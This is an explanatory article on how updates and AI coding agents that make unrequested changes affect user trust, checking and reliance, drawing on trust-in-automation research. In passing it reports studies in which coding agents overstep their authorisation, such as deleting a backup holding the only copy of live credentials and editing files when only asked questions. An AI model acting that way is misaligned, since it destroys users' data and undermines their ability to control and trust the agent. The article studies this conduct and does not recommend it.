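# How unrequested changes by automated systems affect user trust and oversight

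## What counts as an unrequested change, and how people oversee automation

An unrequested change is a change to a computer system or its contents that the user neither asked for nor approved. Software vendors make such changes when they update programs on users' machines or change default settings. So do AI agents, which act for a user by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Researchers in security, psychology and AI have studied, mostly separately, whether people then keep trusting the system, check it more often, restrict it or turn it off.

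The most familiar kind of unrequested change is an update that a vendor pushes to a machine. For example, a Windows user clicks "Shut down", and the computer starts installing a pending update. Windows Latest (2026), a news site that tested a preview version without this behaviour, reported that both "Shut down" and "Restart" had previously worked this way.

A vendor can also change an AI agent's defaults. On 4 March 2026 the AI company Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, from high to medium. The setting governs how long the underlying model works on a problem before it answers, so programmers who had changed nothing now had an agent that spent less time reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made the change because the agent sometimes took so long at high effort that the screen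 seemed frozen.

In the remaining kind, the agent itself acts outside its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were junk and two belonged to the project. The fifth was an old backup holding the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. An overeager action like this goes beyond what the user authorised, although the agent is pursuing the user's own goal.

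### Unrequested changes and errors

An unrequested change need not be a mistake. In spring 2026, two cases arose within weeks of each other in the same Anthropic product. In one, the company lowered the agent's default effort level to medium, and the change worked as designed. In the company's tests, medium effort made the agent slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and a dialog in the program explained the switch. Users complained that the agent had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. In the other case, the company shipped a change on 26 March that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.

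The default worked as intended but was unwanted, while the deletion was carried out incorrectly. Users had asked for neither, and the two were hard for them to tell apart. Anthropic says the overlapping changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The remedies differ, because a bug has to be fixed, while users who don't want a default mainly need a way to change it. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users could raise the effort level manually, but Pro subscribers using Anthropic's desktop app or Cowork, its agent for office work, could not.

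Requested changes go wrong as well. A programmer asks an agent to repair a function and the agent breaks it; that is a failure of capability. Qu and colleagues separate it from a failure of authorisation, for which they give an exact definition. An action *op* is overeager if

*op* ∉ *A* and (ΔΣ<sup>write</sup> ≠ ∅ or ΔΣ<sup>read</sup> ∩ *R* ≠ ∅).

Here *A* is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The first term in the brackets is true if the action alters anything on the machine. The second is true if the action reads from *R*, a predefined list of sensitive places, such as the folder where a programmer keeps access keys. Only the first term describes an unrequested change, because reading a private key, even when unwelcome, doesn't alter any files.

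It can be hard to decide what a user has implicitly requested. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) extended real programming sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. According to an automated judge, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, edited files in 31 of 100 sessions. A human checked ten of the judge's verdicts in this scenario, across several models, and agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the human did not consider a material change. Ten verdicts is a small sample, but a larger one would not settle the disagreement, which was about whether such edits should count.

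It can also be unclear what a user has approved. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 Windows users for *Betrayed by Updates*, and some described installing version 11 of iTunes, Apple's media player, without realising that it would rearrange the whole interface. They had agreed to install the update, but it would be odd to say that they had approved the new layout.

### How automatic updating works

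With automatic updating, a computer downloads new software from the vendor in the background, installs it and restarts if necessary. Updates can close security flaws, but they can also add, remove or rearrange features. Microsoft's *Windows client updates, channels, and tools* describes an annual "feature update" for large changes and "quality updates" for fixes, which typically come out on the second Tuesday of the month. However, Microsoft's *Delivering continuous innovation in Windows 11* lists periodic updates during the year as another route for new features, so an owner cannot assume that a routine update will leave the system looking and working as before.

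Quality updates also include drivers, the software that lets an operating system use a piece of hardware. Microsoft's *What is a driver?* explains that an application that needs data from a device calls the operating system, which calls the driver, which communicates with the hardware. The device's manufacturer usually writes the driver. If a new driver does not suit the device, a printer or sound card can stop working even though nobody has touched it. The owner may have little information to help find the cause. Microsoft did not start adding the type of device, such as display or audio, to the titles of driver updates until 2026, after users complained that many titles were similar or identical.

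The update needs a restart because an installer cannot safely replace parts of the system that are in use. Running programs keep their files open, and the core of the operating system stays in memory as long as the machine is on, so the installer finishes while the system is shutting down or starting up. Updates interrupt people's work because everything has to close first.

Microsoft used to release individual patches for Windows 7 and 8.1, and administrators picked the ones they wanted. When it announced that it would bundle patches instead, Microsoft (2016) blamed fragmentation, meaning that different computers ended up with different sets of patches. Ten independent patches allow 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and twenty allow more than a million, far more than any vendor can test. A cumulative update contains all the earlier fixes, so every up-to-date machine carries the same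 set. But bundling also makes it harder to refuse or undo a single change. Directions on Microsoft's *Cumulative Updates for Windows Server 2008 SP2* (2018) warned administrators that one bad patch could force them to remove an entire bundle. A person who objects to one new feature must accept it or go without the security fixes that come with it.

Vendors then took away the choice of whether to update at all. Windows 8.1 still let people turn updates off in the Control Panel, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 is getting much-needed Windows Update improvements* (2026). Windows 10 removed that option for ordinary users in 2015, and Microsoft let them postpone updates for at most 35 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The argument for forced updates is that they improve security. Vaniea and colleagues cite observations by Microsoft and the security company Symantec that most compromises exploited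 flaws for which the owner had not installed an available fix. Failing to install updates also puts other people at risk, because attackers use infected machines against them.

This is a good argument for forcing security fixes, but not for forcing a new menu on users. The European Union wrote this distinction into law in its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. Where automatic security updates are applicable, manufacturers must turn them on by default, with an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone. They must also supply security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

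Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) names untimely updates and lack of control as the two persistent themes in users' complaints. In April 2026, the company voluntarily began giving testers a 35-day pause on updates that they can renew without limit, power options that never trigger an installation, and a schedule that combines most updates into one monthly restart.

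### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that gives it tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the user stops it. Since the user usually states a goal but not the steps, the model selects most of the individual actions.

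A program can show a permission prompt to get the user's approval before taking an action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code does this before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Auto-approve settings let an agent act without approval each time. One lets the agent edit files in its working folder freely. Another, "auto mode", sends riskier actions to a second model, a classifier, which blocks those it rates as dangerous. The most permissive setting skips nearly all checks. In plan mode, the agent normally reads files and proposes changes but edits nothing until the user accepts the plan.

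Users can add standing rules that allow an action, deny it or require the program to ask first. Anthropic notes that the program enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction typed into the conversation is less reliable than a deny rule, which persists. In auto mode, the classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block an upload of code, but it re-reads the instruction from the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost when the program condenses a long session.

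On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans, and it later extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan. Users who had set a different mode kept it, and the rest saw a notice. Anthropic thus made an unrequested change to how users approve the agent's actions. Like Microsoft, it argues that people use the choice badly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and treats this as a sign of reflexive clicking, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone could reflect either reflexive clicking or the safety of the commands.

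Users may be able to undo only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code records the state of the user's files before each new instruction, and a "rewind" command restores them. But Anthropic warns that rewind only reverses changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands. In the tidy-up test, Claude Code deleted the credentials with a shell command, so rewind would not have recovered them. Rewind also cannot recall a message that the agent has already sent.

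### Trust, reliance and the forms of oversight

Trust is a user's expectation that a system will serve the user's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is letting the system act. Theories of trust in automation distinguish the two because either can occur without the other. A Windows 10 owner who resented updates but could not refuse them relied on the updater without trusting it. A programmer may trust an agent and still approve every command by hand because their employer requires it.

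Calibration is how well a user's trust matches what the system can reliably do. It varies by task, so trust that suits an agent's code edits may be far too high for its deletions. Disuse means rejecting or switching off automation that would have helped. Vaniea and colleagues interviewed a user who refused all iTunes updates after one stopped her from managing an old iPod, so she missed the security fixes too. Misuse means relying on automation more than its reliability warrants, as when someone approves a command without reading it.

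An observer has to know how the system performs before calling someone's refusal of a change disuse, or their approval of an unread change misuse. Some updates introduce serious bugs, and a person who declines one of those has judged well.

Oversight is everything a user does to keep control of a system. It takes six forms, and users can use some version of each with both updates and agents.

| Form | With an update | With an AI agent |
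|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Reading what a pending update contains | Reading the lines the agent changed in a file |
| Approve | Choosing "Update and restart" over "Restart" | Answering a permission prompt or accepting a plan |
| Interrupt | Pausing updates during an exam week | Stopping the agent in the middle of a task |
| Restrict | Accepting security fixes but blocking new drivers | Writing a rule that denies deletions |
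| Undo | Uninstalling last month's update | Rewinding files to an earlier state |
| Switch off | Turning automatic updates off | Ceasing to use the agent |

An unrequested change by definition skips approval, and the user often can't inspect it beforehand. The user can then only notice it afterwards, reverse it if possible, and tighten control over later changes. Where the official controls are missing or tiresome, some people use a workaround, an unofficial way of avoiding or blocking what a system does or demands. A Windows user might block the addresses of Microsoft's update servers to keep out one bad driver, but this would block security fixes too. A programmer tired of approval prompts might write a rule that allows any Python command, which approves nearly everything because a Python script can do nearly anything.

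The central question is whether an unwelcome change makes people watch a system more closely, switch it off or work around it. Closer watching takes time but keeps the benefits of the automation, whereas the other two responses can leave users less protected than before the change. People may also do nothing. After lowering Claude Code's default effort to medium, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to show users they could raise it again, but most stayed on medium. Some may have preferred the faster agent and others may never have noticed the difference, but their settings alone don't show which.

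## What theories of trust in automation predict

Psychologists developed theories of trust in automation to explain why people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. An unrequested change could lead a user to make either mistake.

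### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who also described abuse. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Those people then get whatever duties are left. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. For instance, if designers make an agent show a prompt before nearly every command, the user's job becomes clicking "approve", and the user may stop reading the prompts (misuse) or give up on the agent (disuse).

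According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check flags every dangerous command but also 1% of the safe ones. It will produce about eleven alarms per 1,000 commands, ten of them false. Turning the check off is disuse of the check, and may also be misuse of the agent, which can now run the dangerous command without anyone looking at it.

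### What people base their trust on

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting automation. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. Users can observe performance directly, but usually have to infer process and purpose from the system's behaviour or from what its makers say.

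These grounds correspond to three qualities that *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) identified in relationships between people at work. Ability, which Lee and See match with performance, is competence in a particular area. Integrity, which they match with process, means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence, which they match with purpose, means wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive.

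Mayer and colleagues argue that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently and that a lack of any one can undermine trust. They give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. The employee would hesitate to admit a mistake to a manager who is highly skilled and known for honesty but has no particular attachment to them. A kind manager who doesn't know how the company works could damage the employee's career by accident.

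Predictability alone isn't enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, a vendor that announces each change a month ahead becomes more predictable, but customers who think the changes serve only the vendor have no more reason to trust it.

An unrequested change can therefore damage trust even when the software works well. A Windows update that began when a user clicked "Shut down" may have installed perfectly, but the computer's action did not match the button's label. Mayer and colleagues count agreement between words and actions as part of integrity. Anthropic said it lowered Claude Code's default effort because of long waits. A user who suspected that the company wanted to save on computing would have doubted its benevolence, even if a test showed that the agent still did well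 on most tasks.

Agents can damage trust in the same way. Suppose a programmer asks why a function is slow, and the agent rewrites it correctly. The function now runs faster, so the agent's performance is not in doubt. But the programmer has learned that a question can lead to an edit, and the next question may be about code that must not change. This doubt is mainly about the agent's process, since the edit was meant to help.

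Doubts about purpose should also spread further than doubts about performance. An owner whose printer driver fails has reason to distrust printer drivers, but one who concludes that the vendor puts its own interests first has reason to distrust everything the vendor makes. Lee and See add that trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis, and sturdier when the user understands the motives behind a system. A vendor known only for reliable software would then lose more trust after one bad update than a vendor whose motives users also trust.

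A theory about trust in people may not carry over to machines. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties who seem to act by choice. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people may attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway. Their argument works well for updates, because a company decides to send them, but less well when an overeager agent deletes a particular file, since nobody at the company decided that it should.

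### Automation surprise

People can also lose track of what a system is doing without forming any view of its makers. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes an automation surprise as an event in which an aircraft's automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The surprise follows from an earlier mismatch between what the crew thinks the system will do and what it is set up to do. A wrong input can cause this mismatch, and so can a mode change that the system makes because of sensor readings and its internal logic. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when the plane flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

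Surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have an incomplete picture of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An unrequested change meets the first condition by definition. A device driver that installs in the background often meets the other two, because many computer owners don't know what a driver does and learn of the new one only when the sound stops working. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint from pilots as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in," which would apply equally well to software.

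Woods and Sarter also report that pilots and airlines cope by writing warnings and recipes, and often by restricting parts of the automation, either in general or in difficult situations. Some training managers said the most important thing to learn is when to turn the automation off. This suggests that experienced users will respond to surprises by restricting only the part that caused them. A beginner who can't tell which part caused the trouble is less likely to do that.

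Dealing with automation also tends to take the most effort when work is already going badly. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle: as problems in the underlying work grow, people need to do more monitoring and communicating to cope. For example, a programmer trying to repair a failing website has little time to work out why an agent changed an unrelated file.

Trust theory implies that a vendor should explain its motives. The remedy for surprise is better feedback, such as a clear record of what changed and when. This feedback should help even users who have no opinion about the vendor.

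### Reactance

Better feedback does little for someone who understands a change but resents having no say in it. Psychological reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then. People sometimes restore a freedom by doing what a new rule forbids. For example, underage college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also become hostile to whoever made the rule, and they often find the forbidden option more attractive. Even a benefit can arouse reactance, as when someone feels pressed to return a favour.

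A person can only lose a freedom that they knew about and felt able to exercise. People who had turned updates off in Windows 8.1 lost that freedom when they moved to Windows 10, but people whose first computer ran Windows 10 never had it. Unlike trust theory, this account predicts that the first group will resent forced updates more, even if both groups get the same updates and none of them breaks anything.

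Rosenberg and colleagues report that messages with words like "must" and "should" arouse more reactance than messages with "perhaps" or "maybe". If people try to restore a freedom and fail, they may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead. A vendor that saw complaints about forced updates decline could easily mistake this resignation for trust.

Much of the evidence on reactance comes from experiments with persuasive messages, often on students, so applying it to software is an extrapolation. *The reactive spiral* (2024) reports preliminary evidence that reactance to one threat can carry over to a later, unrelated one. If this holds for software, someone who lost work to a forced restart in the morning may react more strongly to an unrequested edit by another company's agent that afternoon.

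The theories differ most clearly over changes that do no damage:

| Harmless change | Effect on trust | Automation surprise | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, and the user never notices | None | None yet, but the user's picture of the system is out of date | None, because the user perceives no threat |
| Announced in advance, but impossible to refuse | Depends on whether users accept the reason | Unlikely | Likely, especially among users who could refuse before |
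| Easy to refuse, but many users miss the notice | Falls if users think the vendor hid the change | Likely | Weak, because users can still refuse |

### How one bad update can end the learning

These theories do not predict how much harm a user will tolerate, but a simple model of learning gives a rough idea. Suppose a user thinks that every update has the same unknown chance of breaking something. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), can represent the user's belief about that chance. Each breakage adds one to *a*, and each clean update adds one to *b*. A user who starts at Beta(1, 19) expects 5% of updates to break something.

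The next update disables the printer. The belief becomes Beta(2, 19), with a mean of 2/21, or about 9.5%. The user needs 19 clean updates to return to 5%, since 2/(21 + 19) = 1/20. If updates arrive monthly, this takes 19 months.

The user may not wait that long. If a breakage wastes 4 hours and the user values each update at 0.3 hours (18 minutes), an update is worth installing only if its chance of breaking something is below 0.3/4, or 7.5%. The user's estimate is 9.5%, so they switch updates off. Six clean updates would have lowered the estimate to 2/27, or 7.4%, and the user would have kept updates on. With updates off, the user never sees those clean updates, so the estimate stays at 9.5% whether the true rate is 10% or 1%.

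Lee and See describe the same loop: people tend not to use automation they distrust, so they get little information that could restore their trust. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They offered it as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations resist change because they are naturally risk-averse. On this account, someone who refuses updates may be no more cautious by nature than other people, but may have had a bad update early on.

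Suppose, for instance, that the true breakage rate is only 2%. An average update is then worth 0.22 hours to the user, after allowing for breakages. Yet a breakage in any of the first six updates would push the estimate above 7.5%, while a first breakage in the seventh would leave it at 7.4%. The chance of at least one breakage in six updates is 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11%. So roughly one user in nine would permanently give up worthwhile updates because of early bad luck.

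Overconfidence in updates does not persist in the same way, because overconfident users keep installing them and the breakages correct the mistake. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who use an option less when they think it is worse, but don't abandon it. A user who installs every third monthly update would need 57 months instead of 19 to see 19 updates without a breakage.

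Switching off updates is reasonable, given what the user knows. After the breakage, the user believes there is about a 55% chance that the true breakage rate is above 7.5%, which is too high for updates to be worth having. That leaves a 45% chance that they are worth having, so a user who thought further ahead might accept a few more to find out.

Users may also get evidence in other ways, such as from friends whose updates went well. Forced updates keep supplying evidence too, so the learning model predicts that they prevent the frozen belief, but reactance theory predicts that forcing them will provoke resistance. Lee and See point out that people can watch some kinds of automation without relying on them. An operator can check a system that highlights possible targets against the raw image, but can't judge an automatic pump controller without letting it run the pump. An agent in plan mode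 is like the target-highlighting system, because the user can see what it proposes before it edits anything. Someone who has lost trust in an agent could therefore use plan mode to keep learning about it at little risk.

Information can also become outdated. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker whose information becomes more precise each time they accept a new opportunity and returns to a baseline each time they reject one. This may suit software better than a Beta distribution that never discards an observation, since a person who stopped using an agent a year ago knows little about the current version.

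### When reading a prompt pays

With an agent, a user can often choose how closely to watch. Reading a permission prompt before approving it pays only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the proposed action is bad, *d* is the chance that the user would catch a bad action by reading, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of reading. Suppose that reading takes 10 seconds, that the user would catch 80% of bad actions, and that a bad action costs 2 hours, or 7,200 seconds. Reading then pays if *p* is more than 10/(0.8 × 7,200), or 1 bad action in 576 prompts. At exactly that rate, the user would spend 96 minutes reading 576 prompts and save 96 minutes on average. If a bad action costs 40 hours, the threshold falls to 1 in 11,520.

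A careful user can reach the first threshold, 1 in 576, by the twelfth working day at 50 prompts a day. If they start with the same Beta(1, 19) belief, now about bad actions, their estimate after *n* harmless prompts is 1/(20 + *n*), which falls to 1 in 576 after 556 prompts. With 40 hours at stake, reaching the threshold takes 11,500 prompts, or 230 working days.

A user who stops reading at that point is not necessarily careless. Lee and See mention that people may monitor automation about as often as the effort of checking and the chance of failure justify, which would be optimal even though they would miss some failures. One missed failure therefore doesn't prove misuse. To judge whether there was misuse, an observer would need to know the values of *p*, *d*, *L* and *c*.

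A user who has stopped reading also gets worse evidence about *p*, so their estimate can keep getting less accurate instead of staying fixed as it did in the update example. Suppose 1 action in 400 is bad, which makes reading worthwhile when 2 hours are at stake. If a user who doesn't read notices only a quarter of the bad actions, the agent will seem to make 1 bad action in 1,600, and not reading will seem sensible. Lee and See describe this effect: people may monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

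The less carefully a user reads the prompts, the less reason there is to read them at all. If a user starts skimming after a long period without problems and catches only 20% of bad actions, the rate of bad actions at which reading is worthwhile rises from 1 in 576 to 1 in 144 for a 2-hour loss.

Some prompts carry more risk than others, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 concerns a deletion, that 1 deletion in 50 would destroy something that takes 40 hours to replace, and that nothing else the agent does is risky. Only 1 prompt in 50,000 is then bad, so reading every prompt takes more time than it saves. But reading a deletion prompt takes 10 seconds and saves about 38 minutes on average. Users therefore benefit greatly from what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that varies with the particular function, provided they can recognise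 a deletion at a glance or have a rule that makes the program prompt only for deletions.

### Two opposite failures

The two models predict opposite failures. Users who see a system cause harm may switch it off even if keeping it would have helped them, while users who see no problems for a long time may stop checking a system that still needs checking.

Users are more likely to switch the automation off when the harm comes early, is easy to trace to the change, and takes a long time to repair, and when the benefits are hard to see. Users don't notice an attack that a security fix prevented, so they may value an update at 0.3 hours when it is worth 0.6. At 0.6 hours the limit would be 15%, and a single breakage would not have reached it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) lists such misjudged values among the causes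 of disuse, along with failing to recognise that an alternative exists. Lee and See report that people with high confidence in their own skill and low trust in the automation lean towards manual control, so an expert programmer may drop an agent that a beginner would keep.

Users are more likely to stop checking when there are many prompts and harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace to the agent. Lee and See conclude that having other work to do increases this risk, based on studies in which people had to monitor reliable automation alongside other tasks. Auto-approve settings also make it easy to stop checking, since a user can decide once instead of at every prompt.

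The same user could stop reading prompts after a quiet month, then give up on the agent when it deletes something important. However, the learning model doesn't predict that the user will give up. One bad action after 556 harmless ones raises the estimated failure rate from 1 in 576 to 2 in 577, which is enough to make reading prompts worthwhile again. But if a bad action loses the user 2 hours, the expected loss is still only about 25 seconds per action, which is hardly a reason to abandon a useful agent. If users in this position mostly quit, then either their losses were much larger or they were reacting to something other than the failure rate.

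Recent events may affect trust more than the Beta model allows, since the model gives a breakage from five years ago the same weight as yesterday's. Lee and See describe a pattern from laboratory experiments in which a fault's effect on trust is largest at first and then fades exponentially. A user might therefore turn updates off in the first days after a failure and later be willing to turn them back on without having seen any new evidence. If the user remembers to do so, they would see how new updates perform and could revise their belief again.

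The models also count only the user's own hours, so they leave out the harm that an unpatched computer can do to other people and the user's resentment. Suppose that having no say in an update bothers the owner as much as losing *r* hours would. The owner will then want to switch updates off if 4*p* + *r* is more than 0.3. At the starting belief of 5%, the owner will want them off before anything breaks if *r* is more than 0.1 hours, or six minutes. If *r* is more than 18 minutes, the owner will want them off even after a perfect record of clean updates.

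## Laboratory experiments on how failures lower trust and what restores it

Experimenters can deliberately make an automated system fail and watch what its users do. This lets them test predictions that are hard to check in daily life, such as whether trust recovers after a failure, and whether users respond by checking the system more or stop using it. In most of these experiments, the system makes a mistake in a task that people gave it. Very few involve a system that does something nobody asked for.

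### Faults in a simulated plant

In Lee and Moray's *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the set-up. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

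Lee and Moray modelled trust as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. A simplified version is

*T*<sub>*t*</sub> = *φT*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *αP*<sub>*t*</sub> − *βF*<sub>*t*</sub>,

where *T*<sub>*t*</sub> is trust after trial *t*, *P*<sub>*t*</sub> is output, and *F*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. The number *φ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. Suppose that *φ* is 0.7, that a fault costs 2 points of trust, and that output stays the same. Trust is then 2 points lower than it would have been just after the fault, 1.4 points lower one trial later, and about 0.5 points lower after four trials. If the fault recurs on every trial, the shortfall grows towards 2/(1 − 0.7), or 6.7 points. On this model, a driver that stays broken for weeks does far more damage to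 trust than a single failure of the same size.

People cope with lasting faults better than the formula implies. Lee and See report that trust declined only until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. An agent that reformats every file it opens may therefore lose less trust than one that occasionally edits an unrelated file, because users can plan around the reformatting.

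Trust did not always recover fully, even when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control no longer saw the automatic controller at work, which is essentially the hot stove effect.

Distrust also tended to be limited to the part that had failed. After a fault in one controller, operators trusted similar but independent controllers as much as before. This suggests that one bad printer driver need not turn people against all updates. However, the operators could tell which controller had failed, whereas computer owners often can't tell which update caused a problem.

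### When people take over

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, some of which Lee and Moray published in 1994. Operators tended to use an automatic controller when they trusted it more than their own skill, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers.

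Operators also monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray (1996) likewise found in their experiments that people who trusted the automation less used it less and monitored it more. A loss of trust can therefore lead people to monitor automation more closely or switch it off, and their self-confidence helps determine which they do.

Self-confidence depends on the situation as well as the person. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and use more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. After an agent makes an unwelcome edit, a programmer might likewise stop using it on code they know well but keep using it on code they don't understand, where they are least able to spot a bad edit.

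People can also misjudge their own skill. In another experiment that Lee and See describe, the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs, but participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

Later work supports the role of self-confidence. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. In all three, the gap between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used the automation. Making the warehouse task harder didn't change use, but it didn't change participants' self-confidence either. In the first ship experiment, which had four difficulty levels, use differed between the easiest and the hardest.

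Trust alone is less clearly linked to use. Muir and Moray found a high correlation, but Patton reviewed the literature and concluded that the two are not correlated closely enough to use one as a measure of the other. A survey in which users say they no longer trust an agent is therefore weak evidence that they have stopped using it.

Another of Muir and Moray's results has failed to replicate. They found that trust in a machine is based first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. If they are right, a vendor can't count on faith to maintain new users' trust through early problems.

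### What makes a failure cost more trust

Lee and Moray used only two faults per person, so Yang and colleagues tested what happens when failures are frequent. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then took 40 memory tests. In each test, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

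Failures lowered trust in the aid more than successes raised it. The size of each change depended on whether the participant's own answers were right, as well as on the quality of the advice. Bad advice lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was wrong, and good advice raised trust more if the participant's first answer had been wrong. There was weaker evidence that bad advice lowered trust more if the participant's first answer had been right.

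This matters for unrequested changes because the harm they do often depends on luck. Two agents might delete the same file without permission when only one of their users has a backup. The agents are equally dangerous, but the user with the backup will probably be more forgiving and may keep giving the agent the same access until a deletion does lasting damage.

*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites both Lee and Moray and Muir and Moray as evidence that small errors reduce trust even when they don't affect overall performance. It also cites studies in which people who knew a system's limitations beforehand kept most of their trust when it made errors. These studies support telling users in advance what an agent tends to get wrong. Advance notice of an unwanted change may not protect trust in the same way, because the change takes a choice away from the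 user and knowing about a limitation doesn't.

### Abandoning a system after seeing it err

An explanation can also help people trust an automated aid after they have seen it make errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students at Cameron University got advice from an automated aid as they judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it.

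The explanation therefore made people more forgiving without making them better at judging the aid. A vendor that gives a plausible reason for a bad update might keep its users whether or not it has fixed the cause. An explanation would improve calibration only if it helped people predict when the system will fail again.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm that is better than the alternative. Its five studies had between 206 and 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. The experimenters randomly assigned them to see the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, by themselves, by both or by neither. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at one dollar for each forecast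 within five percentiles of the truth.

The model outperformed people in all five studies. Participants who had seen its forecasts were still less likely to choose it than participants who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

This is a clear case of disuse, because the experimenters knew that the model was better. Simple learning from results can't explain it well, since people who had seen the model perform better had evidence in its favour. Self-confidence can't fully explain it either, because in one of the studies the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, and seeing the model err still made people less willing to use it.

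Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm Appreciation* that the 2015 paper studied the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other researchers have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Together with the students' initial trust in the soldier-spotting aid, this suggests that many people start out willing to rely on automation and turn against it after seeing it make mistakes.

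### A small amount of control

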